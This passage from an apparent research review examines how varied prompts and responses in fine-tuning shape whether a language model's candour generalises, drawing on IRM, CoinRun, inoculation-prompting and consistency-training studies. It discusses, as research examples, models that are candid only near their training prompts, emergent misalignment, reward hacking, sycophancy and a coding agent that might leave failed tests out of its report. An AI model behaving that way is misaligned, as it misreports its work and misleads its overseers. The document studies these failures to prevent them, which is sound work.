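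Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They chose colours that agreed with the resulting labels 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Across the two training environments, a classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for one that uses only the digit.

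The digit meets the invariance condition because a high digit has label 1 in 75% of cases in every environment. Colour does not meet it, because red has label 1 in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM, penalty form | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
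| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in training but gained about 50 in the test environment, where it did nearly as well as a model that had no access to the colours. Two training environments were enough to achieve this.

### What the guarantees need

Two environments are not enough in general. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear predictors, invariance across the training environments extends to all related environments if the number of training environments is at least

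$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly how many independent features it keeps. With 100 inputs and ten features kept, that comes to 100 environments. The environments must also differ enough from one another. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so splitting them apart adds nothing.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) points out that this theorem doesn't show that solving the IRM objective will produce a representation of the right rank. The paper studies a simpler classification problem in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have one that changes between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more training environments than environmental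 features. Otherwise, the predictor that minimises the objective uses some of the environmental features and has a lower training loss than the ideal one.

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more worrying result for non-linear predictors. They constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features everywhere else. It is identical to the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, and its penalty is close to zero. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves on nearly every input like a predictor produced by ordinary training. The only sure protection is training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones, and the researchers argue that ordinary training should then do about as well.

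This predictor resembles the kind of model the third view describes, which is candid on anything close to its training prompts and behaves differently on prompts further away. This is only an analogy, because Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such a predictor exists and scores well, but did not prove that training a language model would produce one.

The penalty has its own weakness, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. One bit represents the digit, the other represents the colour, and the label is +1 or −1. The digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They compared ordinary training, the original IRM objective and the linear form of IRM that the penalty approximates.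 The first two columns of numbers below give each method's prediction when the digit points to +1, and the last gives its squared loss in a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Colour also points to +1 | Colour points to −1 | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
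| Linear form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The original objective correctly ignores colour, but the linear form relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Kamath and colleagues show that adding training environments, even infinitely many, does not change the linear form's predictor as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. This happens because the linear form only tests whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would improve results in an environment. That test is much weaker than the invariance condition, and some rules that use colour can pass it in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching set of coloured digits, the penalty form did about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

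### How IRM compares with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other methods for coping with new environments. It reports results from 45,900 networks trained on seven image datasets, with one environment held out for testing each time. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three procedures used to choose the training settings.

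Their results on Colored MNIST depended heavily on that choice. IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when they chose settings using only data from the training environments, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they chose settings by accuracy in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose IRM's settings. This probably inflates the results in the table above. A developer who wants a trait to hold in situations nobody has foreseen can't choose settings this way, because there is no test environment for those situations.

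IRM has a better record on text, at least under controlled conditions. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three methods to plant shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, which made nine set-ups. In one, they inserted a word into book reviews. The word agreed with the review's label (helpful or unhelpful) 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Test accuracy was 11.7% with ordinary training and 67.2% with IRM. IRM did better on the test in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set.

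Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link for the test. Test accuracy over ten pairs of professions averaged 43.35% with ordinary training and 78.78% with IRM. In another experiment, they added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A heavy IRM penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to misleading names, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%.

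These experiments trained only a single linear layer on top of a small, frozen language model, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning a whole model. Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments so that the strength of the shortcut differed between them. When they reduced this difference to zero, IRM became equivalent to ordinary training, because there was no instability left to penalize. This helps explain the poor results on image datasets, since an ordinary collection of datasets may vary in many ways but not in the strength of the shortcut.

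### When every response shows the trait

In all these problems the label varies. Some images have label 0 and others label 1, and the learner has to work out which features go with which. The candour set is different because all of its responses are candid. To see what IRM can do with it, treat the prompt as the input $X$, and let the label $Y$ be 1 if the training response shows the trait and 0 if it does not. Then for any representation $\Phi$, any features $h$ that occur in training and any environment $e$,

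$$P(Y^e = 1 \mid \Phi(X^e) = h) = 1$$

The invariance condition compares these probabilities across environments. Because the label is constant, they all equal 1, so every representation satisfies the condition, including one that keeps only the topic, one that keeps only the prompt's length, and one that keeps nothing. The condition therefore cannot be used here to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

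The penalty is no more use. Take any rule that shows the trait on every training prompt. Its loss is zero in every environment. Since a loss can't fall below zero, no environment would gain from larger or smaller predictions, so the gradient is zero too. The full objective, loss plus penalty, is then zero for every rule that fits the data, whatever the value of $\lambda$. "Always be candid" scores zero, and so does "be candid unless the prompt mentions a tool", provided that no training prompt mentions a tool. (With the logarithmic loss that language models use, the loss only approaches zero as the model grows more confident, and the same conclusion holds in the limit.)

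Dividing this data into environments therefore does not help IRM select among the rules that fit it. This holds even if a developer labels the cooking questions as one environment and the tax questions as another, or collects a hundred more environments.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, proved a more general result that supports the same conclusion. When environments differ in which inputs they contain but agree on the right output for each input, IRM and ordinary training arrive at the same predictor given enough data, and they need similar amounts of data to get there. They also tested both methods on several versions of Colored MNIST. Neither method had a clear advantage when only the choice of images linked colour to the label, so that the right label for each image stayed the same across environments. IRM did much better on the other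 versions, in which the link itself varied.

Varied prompts with a constant trait are a special case of environments that differ only in their inputs. But the proof also assumes that every possible input can occur in every environment. A candour set without tools breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either method will produce candour when tools are present. In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a student similarly says that without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on inputs that no training environment covers.

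If some rule makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training can in principle find a rule that holds everywhere, though it would need data from many environments. A constant trait meets that condition trivially, so the result depends on how much of the space of prompts the training data cover.

The constant-label argument is a derivation that holds exactly for a yes-or-no label. It applies to a language model only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, fine-tuning teaches a model whole responses whose wording changes with the prompt, so the training target is constant only at the level of the trait. Second, candour data are usually only part of post-training. If the rest of the data reward flattery, the trait is no longer constant, and the model may associate candour with a cue, much as Dubiński and colleagues' models associated misalignment with a coding format.

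### The rules that variety leaves standing

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds nothing when the trait is constant, but varied prompts can still help under ordinary training because each new kind of prompt is another case where a wrong rule could fail.

In a simple example, ten yes-or-no features describe the context of a prompt. Seven vary in the training data, such as whether the topic is technical, whether the user is upset and whether the message is long. The other three never change. No prompt offers the model tools, every prompt opens a new conversation, and the response never has to judge the model's own work. A feature's usual value is the one it has in the first training example. A rule of the form "show the trait only if these features have their usual values" can list any of the ten features or none, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such rules.

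A rule cannot fit the data if its list includes a feature that varied. For example, a rule that requires a calm user predicts no candour for the woman whose father has died, but her training response is candid. The rules that fit therefore list only fixed features. Each of the three fixed features can be on the list or off it, so exactly $2^3 = 8$ rules fit, including the one with an empty list, under which the model shows the trait unconditionally.

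If the developer adds some candid responses from late in long conversations, one more feature varies and $2^2 = 4$ rules remain. If the developer also offers tools in some of the prompts, another feature varies and two rules remain.

| Show the trait only if | Fits after adding long conversations? | Predicts a candid report of the four failed tests? |
|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | Yes | Yes |
| there are no tools | Yes | No |
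| the conversation is new | No | No |
| the work is not the model's own | Yes | No |
| there are no tools and the conversation is new | No | No |
| there are no tools and the work is not the model's own | Yes | No |
| the conversation is new and the work is not the model's own | No | No |
| all three hold | No | No |

All eight rules give the same answer on every prompt in the original training set and in a test set from the same source. A thousand more questions about custard and taxes would not eliminate any of them, because those questions vary only features that have already varied. But a single candid example that changes all seven features at once would eliminate as many of these rules as a million examples would.

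That last result depends on the simple form of the rules. The ten features define 1,024 contexts, and the training data can cover at most the 128 in which the three fixed features have their usual values. If any pattern of contexts could be a rule, a rule could do anything in the other 896, so $2^{896}$ different rules would fit even if the data covered all 128. Rules such as "be candid unless the user is upset and the topic is technical" would also fit the data until a training example combined the two conditions. The number eight is therefore exact for this simple family of rules, but it isn't an estimate for a real model.

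### What decides between the remaining rules

The data fit all eight rules equally well, so something else must determine which one the model learns. One influence is the model's prior, meaning the rules it tends towards before fine-tuning. For a rough calculation, assume the prior gives each feature a probability $q$ of being on the rule's list, independently of the others. After training has eliminated the rules that don't fit, the probability of the unconditional rule is

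$$P(\text{unconditional} \mid \text{data}) = (1 - q)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of features that never varied. If $q$ is 0.5, all the rules are equally likely to begin with, and the unconditional rule ends up with a probability of 12.5% when three features are fixed and 25% when two are. If $q$ is 0.1, it gets 73% and 81%. Variety matters a good deal in the first case and much less in the second.

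The three views can be read as disagreeing about $q$. On the character view, $q$ is low for most features, because the candid people in pretraining text don't stop being candid when a conversation gets long. On the context view, $q$ is high for at least some features. A single value is too crude in any case, because a model may be readier to tie its behaviour to some features than to others. Zhao and colleagues found that misalignment was tied much more closely to a system prompt about an artificial being than to one with an arbitrary session number.

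The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, also affects which rule the model learns. Arjovsky and colleagues note that when many solutions have zero training error, common optimisers tend to find a simple one. They see this as a danger because a spurious feature, such as green ground, is often simpler to detect than the real one. For a constant trait, though, the simplest rule is probably to show the trait in every response, since this doesn't require detecting any feature of the prompt. If so, the tendency towards simple solutions favours broad transfer as long as nothing else in training contradicts the trait. If other data do contradict it, the unconditional rule no longer fits, and the simplest rule that does may depend on whatever superficial feature distinguishes the trait's examples.

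Developers can also vary a feature artificially. Image researchers routinely crop, flip and recolour training pictures while keeping the labels the same, so that the model's predictions depend less on whatever changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "feature removal" and say it helps with new environments if the practitioner is lucky enough to remove the right features. Consistency training applies a similar idea to prompts. In both cases the developer has to decide in advance which features should not matter, whereas IRM was meant to discover them from the data.

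### How varying one feature removed a proxy in CoinRun

An older experiment shows the same pattern in a network trained on a video game. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents on program-generated levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. The layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level.

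When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places after training, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training on varied layouts had taught it to handle new layouts without teaching it to seek the coin. When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes, spreading coins over only the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

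This sort of failure is easy to miss in a test because it can look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained in the standard way collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected them in 55.50%. The trained agent ran into the coins on its way and was not seeking them.

At least two wrong rules fitted the training levels, "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it ran on through the wall in all 114 trials. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different rules from the same levels.

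In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Either colour or shape was enough to identify the goal in training, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. The reward didn't favour colour, so a bias in the network or the training procedure must have led the agent to follow colour rather than shape.

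A third experiment suggests that counting the rules that varied training data logically rules out can overstate the effect of variety. The goal was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. One level with the cheese elsewhere is logically enough to refute the rule "go to the corner". But when Langosco and colleagues instead spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Training doesn't eliminate a rule at the first counterexample, and a rule that is nearly always right may survive because its occasional failures reduce reward only slightly.

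CoinRun is only an analogy for language models, not evidence about them. Its agents were small networks that learned everything from the game, so they had no prior knowledge that favoured the coin over the edge of the screen as the goal. A pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about candid people and could generalise far better from equally ambiguous data. It could also generalise wrongly because of associations that a network trained only on a game would never have learned.

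### Traits that should depend on context

The right rule so far has been unconditional, but many traits should appear only in some contexts. A model should refuse dangerous requests and help with harmless ones, and it should point out a fault only when there is one.

Suppose one of the three fixed features should matter. In refusal training, for example, that feature might be that every request in the training set is dangerous. The same eight rules fit, but the unconditional rule, "always refuse", is now one of the wrong ones. If the developer adds harmless requests with helpful answers, that rule fails, as does every other rule that doesn't have danger as a condition. The four rules that do have it remain. If the developer instead adds the same harmless requests with refusals, the other four remain. The added prompts rule out four rules in both cases, but the responses determine which four.

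It follows that, within the family of rules above, varied prompts with a constant response can only show a model that a feature is irrelevant. The model can learn that a feature is relevant only from examples where the response changes with it. This fits Murray and colleagues' finding that Tülu 3 wrongly denied fewer true inventions once its training data included some questions about true inventions.

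The same example can provide a contrast for one trait and only add variety for another. In the custard example, the recipe works and the response says so. The response contains no bad news, so the example counts against a fault-finding trait. But the response is still candid, which shows that candour doesn't depend on something being wrong.

When the responses vary, a model can again learn spurious features, and the invariance condition can help rule them out. For example, suppose half of the requests in each of two sources of refusal data are dangerous. In the first source, 90% of the dangerous requests and 10% of the harmless ones are short. In the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. Refusal is then the right response to 90% of short requests in the first source and 60% in the second, but to every dangerous request in both. The condition therefore rules out length as a basis for refusal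 and allows danger. Ordinary training could reach the same rule here, because danger predicts the response perfectly and length doesn't. But if every dangerous request were short and every harmless one long in both sources, neither method could distinguish the two features.

The safest contrasting examples are therefore pairs that differ only in the feature that should matter. A developer could build such a pair from OpenAI's example of made-up government statistics by giving the satirist's request and the request for a real briefing the same wording except for the purpose. Only the purpose could then explain the different responses.

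## Which kinds of variation in prompts and responses widen transfer

A developer can add variety to the candour set by rewording the custard question, replacing it with one about roses, putting a different system prompt before it, or keeping it unchanged and writing several candid answers. These methods correct different mistakes. The first three change the prompt, which helps teach the model when to be candid. Writing extra answers to the same question can't do that, because the context stays the same and all eight rules that fit the original candour data would still fit. But extra answers can teach the model that candour is more than a particular form of words.

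### Changing the instructions around a prompt

Text that stays the same throughout training can become a cue for a trait, even if it is unrelated to that trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven setups from two earlier papers on inoculation prompting. In each setup, they tracked one trait that a developer would want to keep and one they would want to suppress. They trained models with neutral instructions, a fixed inoculation prompt, many rephrasings of that prompt, or a fixed irrelevant sentence such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise."

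Their clearest results come from a setup called trait distillation. A model answered about 10,000 ordinary requests while showing two traits, such as writing in French and using capital letters, and they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on the answers. Every training request began with a short prefix. When the prefix was always the same request for the unwanted trait, the fine-tuned model almost completely lost the wanted trait too when tested without a prefix. It stopped answering in French, although the prefix had asked only for capitals. Irrelevant prefixes had a similar effect. In two other pairs of traits, a model trained with an irrelevant prefix showed neither trait when tested without it.

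Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed request with thousands of rephrasings. This restored most of the wanted trait, while the unwanted trait stayed suppressed or rose only slightly. But in most of the other setups, rephrasing also brought back the unwanted trait.

| Setup | Fixed irrelevant prompt | Rephrased inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | Strongly suppressed some traits | Restored the wanted trait and little of the unwanted one |
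| Spanish and capitals | Improved transfer to chat | Restored both traits |
| Bad medical advice | One prompt partly suppressed broad misalignment | Restored most of the bad advice and most of the misalignment |
| Insecure code | One prompt suppressed broad misalignment | Restored the misalignment |
| Reward hacking | Moderately suppressed some traits | Restored most of the misalignment |
| Short Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
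| Persuasive replies | Moderately reduced toxicity | Inconclusive |

In the setups on medical advice, code and reward hacking, the "wanted" trait is the one trained directly, such as giving bad medical advice, and the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment. The two are closely connected, so their returning together isn't surprising. Riché and Warncke also measured the bad medical advice on the training examples, so we can learn little about transfer from its return there.

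Rephrasing a request for a trait removes a fixed cue, but it may also weaken the inoculation, because the model takes longer to connect the trait with a request whose wording keeps changing. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much each effect contributed. A cleaner test for a developer training a model to be candid would compare one irrelevant prompt with thousands of different ones.

The results still suggest a risk for that developer, because varying the context seems to widen the transfer of whatever the responses have in common, including traits the developer doesn't want. If all the candid responses also find fault with something, varied system prompts could spread the fault-finding along with the candour.

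Even a small change in the system prompt between training and testing can affect the results. In the experiments on insecure code and reward hacking, the researchers trained some models under Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and calls it a helpful assistant, and tested them under "You are a helpful assistant." These models showed less emergent misalignment than models trained and tested under the second prompt. A researcher who saw only the lower figure might underestimate how far the training had generalised.

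In the setup with Spanish and capitals, which repeats Tan and colleagues' experiment with rewritten maths answers, training with irrelevant system prompts instead improved the transfer of the two traits to ordinary chat. On new maths problems the prompts made no difference, since the model already showed both traits almost all the time. Riché and Warncke call the improvement surprising and don't explain it. The result shows that a constant prompt doesn't always confine what the model learns under it.

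Zhao and colleagues' account allows for such exceptions, since an irrelevant prompt may evoke a persona close to the default. Their method of aligning the playful mentor persona with the default also had an effect, though a weaker one, when the target was instead an amnesiac, an angel or a competitor. The narrowness of sycophancy that the model later learned under the mentor prompt was then 11.3 to 14.0 points instead of 26.0. For reward hacking, narrowness was 7.4 to 11.6 points instead of 18.5, and for goblins it barely changed. Here too, some of the effect may come from the extra training alone.

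Each point in Riché and Warncke's plots comes from a single training run. Conditional behaviour varied greatly between Dubiński and colleagues' repeated runs, so any one comparison might be due to chance. The effect recurred in several setups, which is better evidence. Two setups gave little information for other reasons. In the Python problems, no significant misalignment appeared, and one inoculation prompt asked for exactly what the training responses did, so the model had almost nothing to learn from them. In the persuasion setup, the untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, whereas the original researchers had reported about 0.08, so training made it less persuasive instead of more.

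Rephrasing prompts also leaves some features constant. Thousands of differently worded requests for a playful answer still have the same meaning, and the markers that enclose a system prompt appear whatever the prompt contains. Riché and Warncke note that traits learned under varied system prompts can still weaken when there is no system prompt. A developer who varies system prompts should therefore probably include some examples without one.

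### Changing the topic or task

The best-controlled evidence on varied topics comes from research on whether models can follow new instructions. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models from scratch to follow instructions for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "aa" with "bac", which turns "caaba" into "cbacba". They kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of different instructions.

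Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions never learned to follow new ones, even with thousands of examples of each. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, with a sharp change at around 400. When some instructions didn't apply to the string and the correct response was to leave it unchanged, models trained on only a few instructions left every string unchanged, even when the instruction did apply.

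The number of instructions was not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on restricted families of instructions, such as those involving only strings of repeated letters like "aaabbbccc". The models could follow new instructions from the same family, but their accuracy on less restricted ones was always zero. Mixing two families, repeated letters and repeated patterns, did not help. Adding a third, in which patterns alternated with their mirror images, let the models follow unrestricted instructions. A developer who wrote thousands of new questions about food might have a similar problem, because all the questions would belong to the same family.

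A further experiment varied how often the letters to be replaced appeared in the string, and tested the models on strings with one to 20 occurrences.

| Occurrences in training | Accuracy with 500 instructions | Accuracy with 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 41% |
| Always 10 | 0% | 71% |
| Always 20 | 7% | 28% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 62% | 94% |

With 500 instructions, models failed almost completely when the number of occurrences never changed, but did fairly well when it varied, so varying the number of occurrences partly made up for having few instructions. With 200 instructions, models scored zero even when the number of occurrences varied.

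*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) extended this work to a pretrained model, Mistral 7B, which had to apply algebra rules to long expressions. With 50,000 training examples, the model applied unfamiliar rules better when the examples covered more rules, even though it saw fewer examples of each. When the goal was to specialize the model in one kind of rule, replacing some of the examples of that kind with examples of other kinds helped, but replacing too many hurt because too few specialist examples remained.

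These experiments measure an ability, and a trait may behave differently. A model can't follow a new rewriting instruction unless it has learned what such instructions mean, and the small models had no earlier training to teach them this. A pretrained model has already learned about characters it can draw on. This may be why training on a single topic was enough to spread bad advice or sycophancy to other topics in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, while the small models needed hundreds of different instructions. Varied topics probably matter more for a trait that the model has rarely encountered.

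### Rewording the same prompt

Rewording is the easiest way to get more prompts, since a model can produce any number of paraphrases. The most extreme form keeps the text the same and changes only how it is divided into tokens. For example, "custard" could reach the model as one token or as "cust" and "ard". Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested whether more encodings of the same prompts could replace different prompts.

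The experiments used consistency training, in which a model learns to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. The main run, on Llama 3.2 3B, had 320 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones, with eight unusual encodings each time it used a prompt. Other runs kept a half, a quarter or an eighth of the prompts. These runs tested each smaller set both with eight encodings per prompt and with enough encodings (16, 32 or 64) to keep the total number of encoded prompts the same.

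The table gives the share of unsafe responses to new harmful requests in a safety test and the change in the model's score on school maths problems. Before training, 39.4% of the model's responses in the safety test were unsafe.

| Prompts kept | Unsafe, extra encodings | Unsafe, no extra encodings | Maths, extra encodings | Maths, no extra encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 2.2% | – | −7.5 points |
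| Half | 5.7% | 5.9% | −7.3 points | −6.7 points |
| A quarter | 6.4% | 5.4% | −33.8 points | −21.9 points |
| An eighth | 20.6% | 6.0% | −25.9 points | −15.9 points |

Extra encodings did not make up for having fewer prompts. The model trained on 64 encodings per prompt saw an eighth as many prompts as the model trained on eight encodings per prompt. It was much less safe and lost more of its ability at maths. All the models still learned the training task well, and even on harmful requests they had not seen, they responded to different encodings far more consistently than before training. A developer who measured only that consistency would have missed most of the difference between the models.

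Part of the harm may come from the experiment's design, since the runs with more encodings put less weight on preserving the model's response to the ordinary prompt. Wolf and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it. When they kept the same weighting but trained the model to match its internal activity across encodings instead of its outputs, the number of prompts made little difference to safety or maths. The finding therefore applies to consistency training on outputs, and it rests on one model with one training run per condition.

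Paraphrases should do at least somewhat better than new encodings, because they change the words and can vary features such as politeness or length, which is useful if those features could become cues. The false denials of correct sums that Murray and colleagues report show that the form of a question can matter a great deal. But paraphrases keep the same subject, so paraphrasing the custard question won't produce a question about a failed test run.

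### Writing several responses to one prompt

When responses share the same wording, a model can easily learn the wording instead of the trait. Suppose every response in the candour set opens with "To be frank". The model can lower its loss on every example by learning that phrase, while the rest of each response varies and provides a less consistent training signal. The model might also come to rely on the phrase. If candid content always followed it in training, the model could be less candid in a test report whose fixed format leaves no room for the phrase.

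The loss function makes this more likely because, at each position, SFT counts only the training example's token as correct, even if many others would be just as good. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that on small datasets this leads models to concentrate on the most common patterns, neglect rare ones, and lose some of the variety they learned in pretraining. A candid response with an unusual opening may then have little influence when hundreds of others open alike.

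An obvious remedy is to train on several different responses to each prompt. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, tested this with one, two, four, eight and 16 responses per prompt. They begin with how much the average training loss would vary between one random sample of data and another:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y \mid x}}{NK}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of responses to each. $V_x$ measures how much the loss differs between prompts, and $V_{y \mid x}$ how much it differs between responses to the same prompt. More responses shrink the second term, but only more prompts can shrink the first. If a prompt costs $C_p$ and a response costs $C_r$, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

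$$K = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y \mid x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, this works out to about 3.3 responses per prompt for a set of programming problems and 1.1 for a set of dialogues. Going from one response per prompt to two lowered the loss on held-out responses by 10.1% for the programming problems and 1.8% for the dialogues.

On a dataset of general instructions, Amin and colleagues found that the loss fell in all seven models every time they added responses. Each model's best setting lowered the loss by 0.071 to 0.161 per token compared with using a single response. The models got better at predicting responses they hadn't seen, including some of the less common kinds.

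This improvement is not evidence of a stronger or broader trait. If every held-out response $y$ is candid, its loss has two parts:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(\text{candid} \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{candid})$$

The first part of the loss depends on how often the model is candid, and the second on how well it predicts a particular candid response. If training raises the model's rate of candour from 10% to 100%, the first part falls by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Over a 200-token response, that is about 0.012 per token, a sixth of the smallest improvement that Amin and colleagues found. Changes in how well the model predicts content and wording could therefore easily obscure a complete change in its disposition. The held-out responses also came from the same dataset as the training responses, so the loss doesn't measure transfer to a new kind of context.

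Amin and colleagues also compared new responses with new wordings of the prompt, using items that each had four paraphrases and four valid responses.

| Training data for each item | Loss on held-out responses |
|---|---|
| One wording, one response | 1.691 |
| One wording, four responses | 1.622 |
| Four wordings, each with a different response | 1.616 |
| Four wordings, each with nearly the same response | 1.630 |
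| Four wordings, four responses to each | 1.566 |

The paper describes the condition with nearly identical responses as substantially weaker, but that condition achieved about four fifths of the improvement that four different responses did (0.061 against 0.075). So most of the benefit did not depend on clearly different responses. Some of it may come from training on four times as many examples as the first condition had.

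How developers choose the responses also matters. When Amin and colleagues kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest, the fine-tuned model earned the highest rewards, but its outputs were the least varied and it was the worst at predicting held-out responses. A developer who generates many candid responses and keeps the most candid could get a similar result. If the scorer tends to give blunt responses higher scores, the selected responses will mostly be blunt, much as OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins.

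Responses can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in content. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through post-training and compared 16 responses to each prompt. In the stories written by one version, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

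How much variety a model lost seemed to depend on its training data. The version trained on two teacher models' reasoning lost 62% of its variety in meaning during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues found that further SFT on data from more sources reduced the loss to 38%, although the two rounds of training also differed in other ways. For the candour set, this suggests that a developer should check what the responses say as well as how they say it, because eight differently worded responses that all call a poem's ending weak would still train the model to treat endings as weak.

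### Separating the four kinds of variation

None of these studies shows which kind of variation does most to widen the transfer of a trait. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, come closest to the design needed to show this. They built datasets of fixed size from a pool of 117,000 prompts, varied either the prompts or the responses, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each. With 10,000 examples, going from the narrowest to the widest range of prompt topics raised the model's score by about 2.4 points. Going from the least to the most varied vocabulary in the prompts lowered the score by about 5.5 points, while the same change in the responses raised it by about 5.4.

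However, the score measured general helpfulness, not any particular trait. The same model wrote all the training responses and judged the results, so a fine-tuned model may have gained points for resembling the judge. Li and colleagues did not vary the system prompt or write several responses to one prompt.

A direct experiment would train the same model on the same trait several times, changing one kind of variation each time. If the trait were candour, each training set could contain 2,000 examples based on 250 questions.

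| Version | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 250 cooking questions with one response each, repeated eight times |
| Rewording | The same cooking questions, each in eight wordings |
| Topic | 250 questions from eight subjects with one response each, repeated eight times |
| Surroundings | The same cooking questions under eight system prompts or formats |
| Responses | The same cooking questions, each with eight differently worded candid responses |

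Some of the recipes in every version should work, so that a model can't fit the data by always finding fault. The experiment also needs a second baseline with 2,000 different cooking questions, because repeated examples encourage memorisation and some other versions contain fewer exact repeats. Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds.

Each test should change one identifiable thing, such as the subject, the system prompt or the length of the conversation. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a useful way to do this in an experiment on how models learn facts. Each fact appears in only some of a fixed set of templates, and the rest can be used to test it. The templates can differ in where the fact appears, in the statistics of the surrounding text, or in both, while their number stays the same. Researchers could similarly train on some combinations of question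 and system prompt and keep others for the test.

The coding agent's report would come last because it changes several things at once. Its score should depend on whether it mentions the four failed tests, not on how frank it sounds.

If models associate candour with the contexts in which they learned it, the version with eight system prompts should be much more candid than the others under an unfamiliar system prompt. If candour comes from a character the model has already learned, the versions should differ less. But they would also differ little if the starting model was already candid nearly everywhere, so the researchers would need to measure its candour first, and perhaps choose a trait it rarely shows.

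## Whether training for identical answers teaches the right invariance

Consistency training is the most literal way to pair varied prompts with a uniform response, because it teaches the model to answer an altered prompt as it would the original. Wolf and colleagues altered only the encoding of their prompts, but researchers have more often used it to reduce sycophancy, especially a model's tendency to adopt an answer the user suggests.

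Suppose a model has to multiply −8 by −4 and choose between A (−4), B (4), C (32) and D (−32). It answers C when the prompt contains only the question. If the user adds "I think the answer is B", the same model may answer B. The added sentence is a cue, meaning text that points to one option without giving evidence for it. Consistency training should make the model answer C both times.

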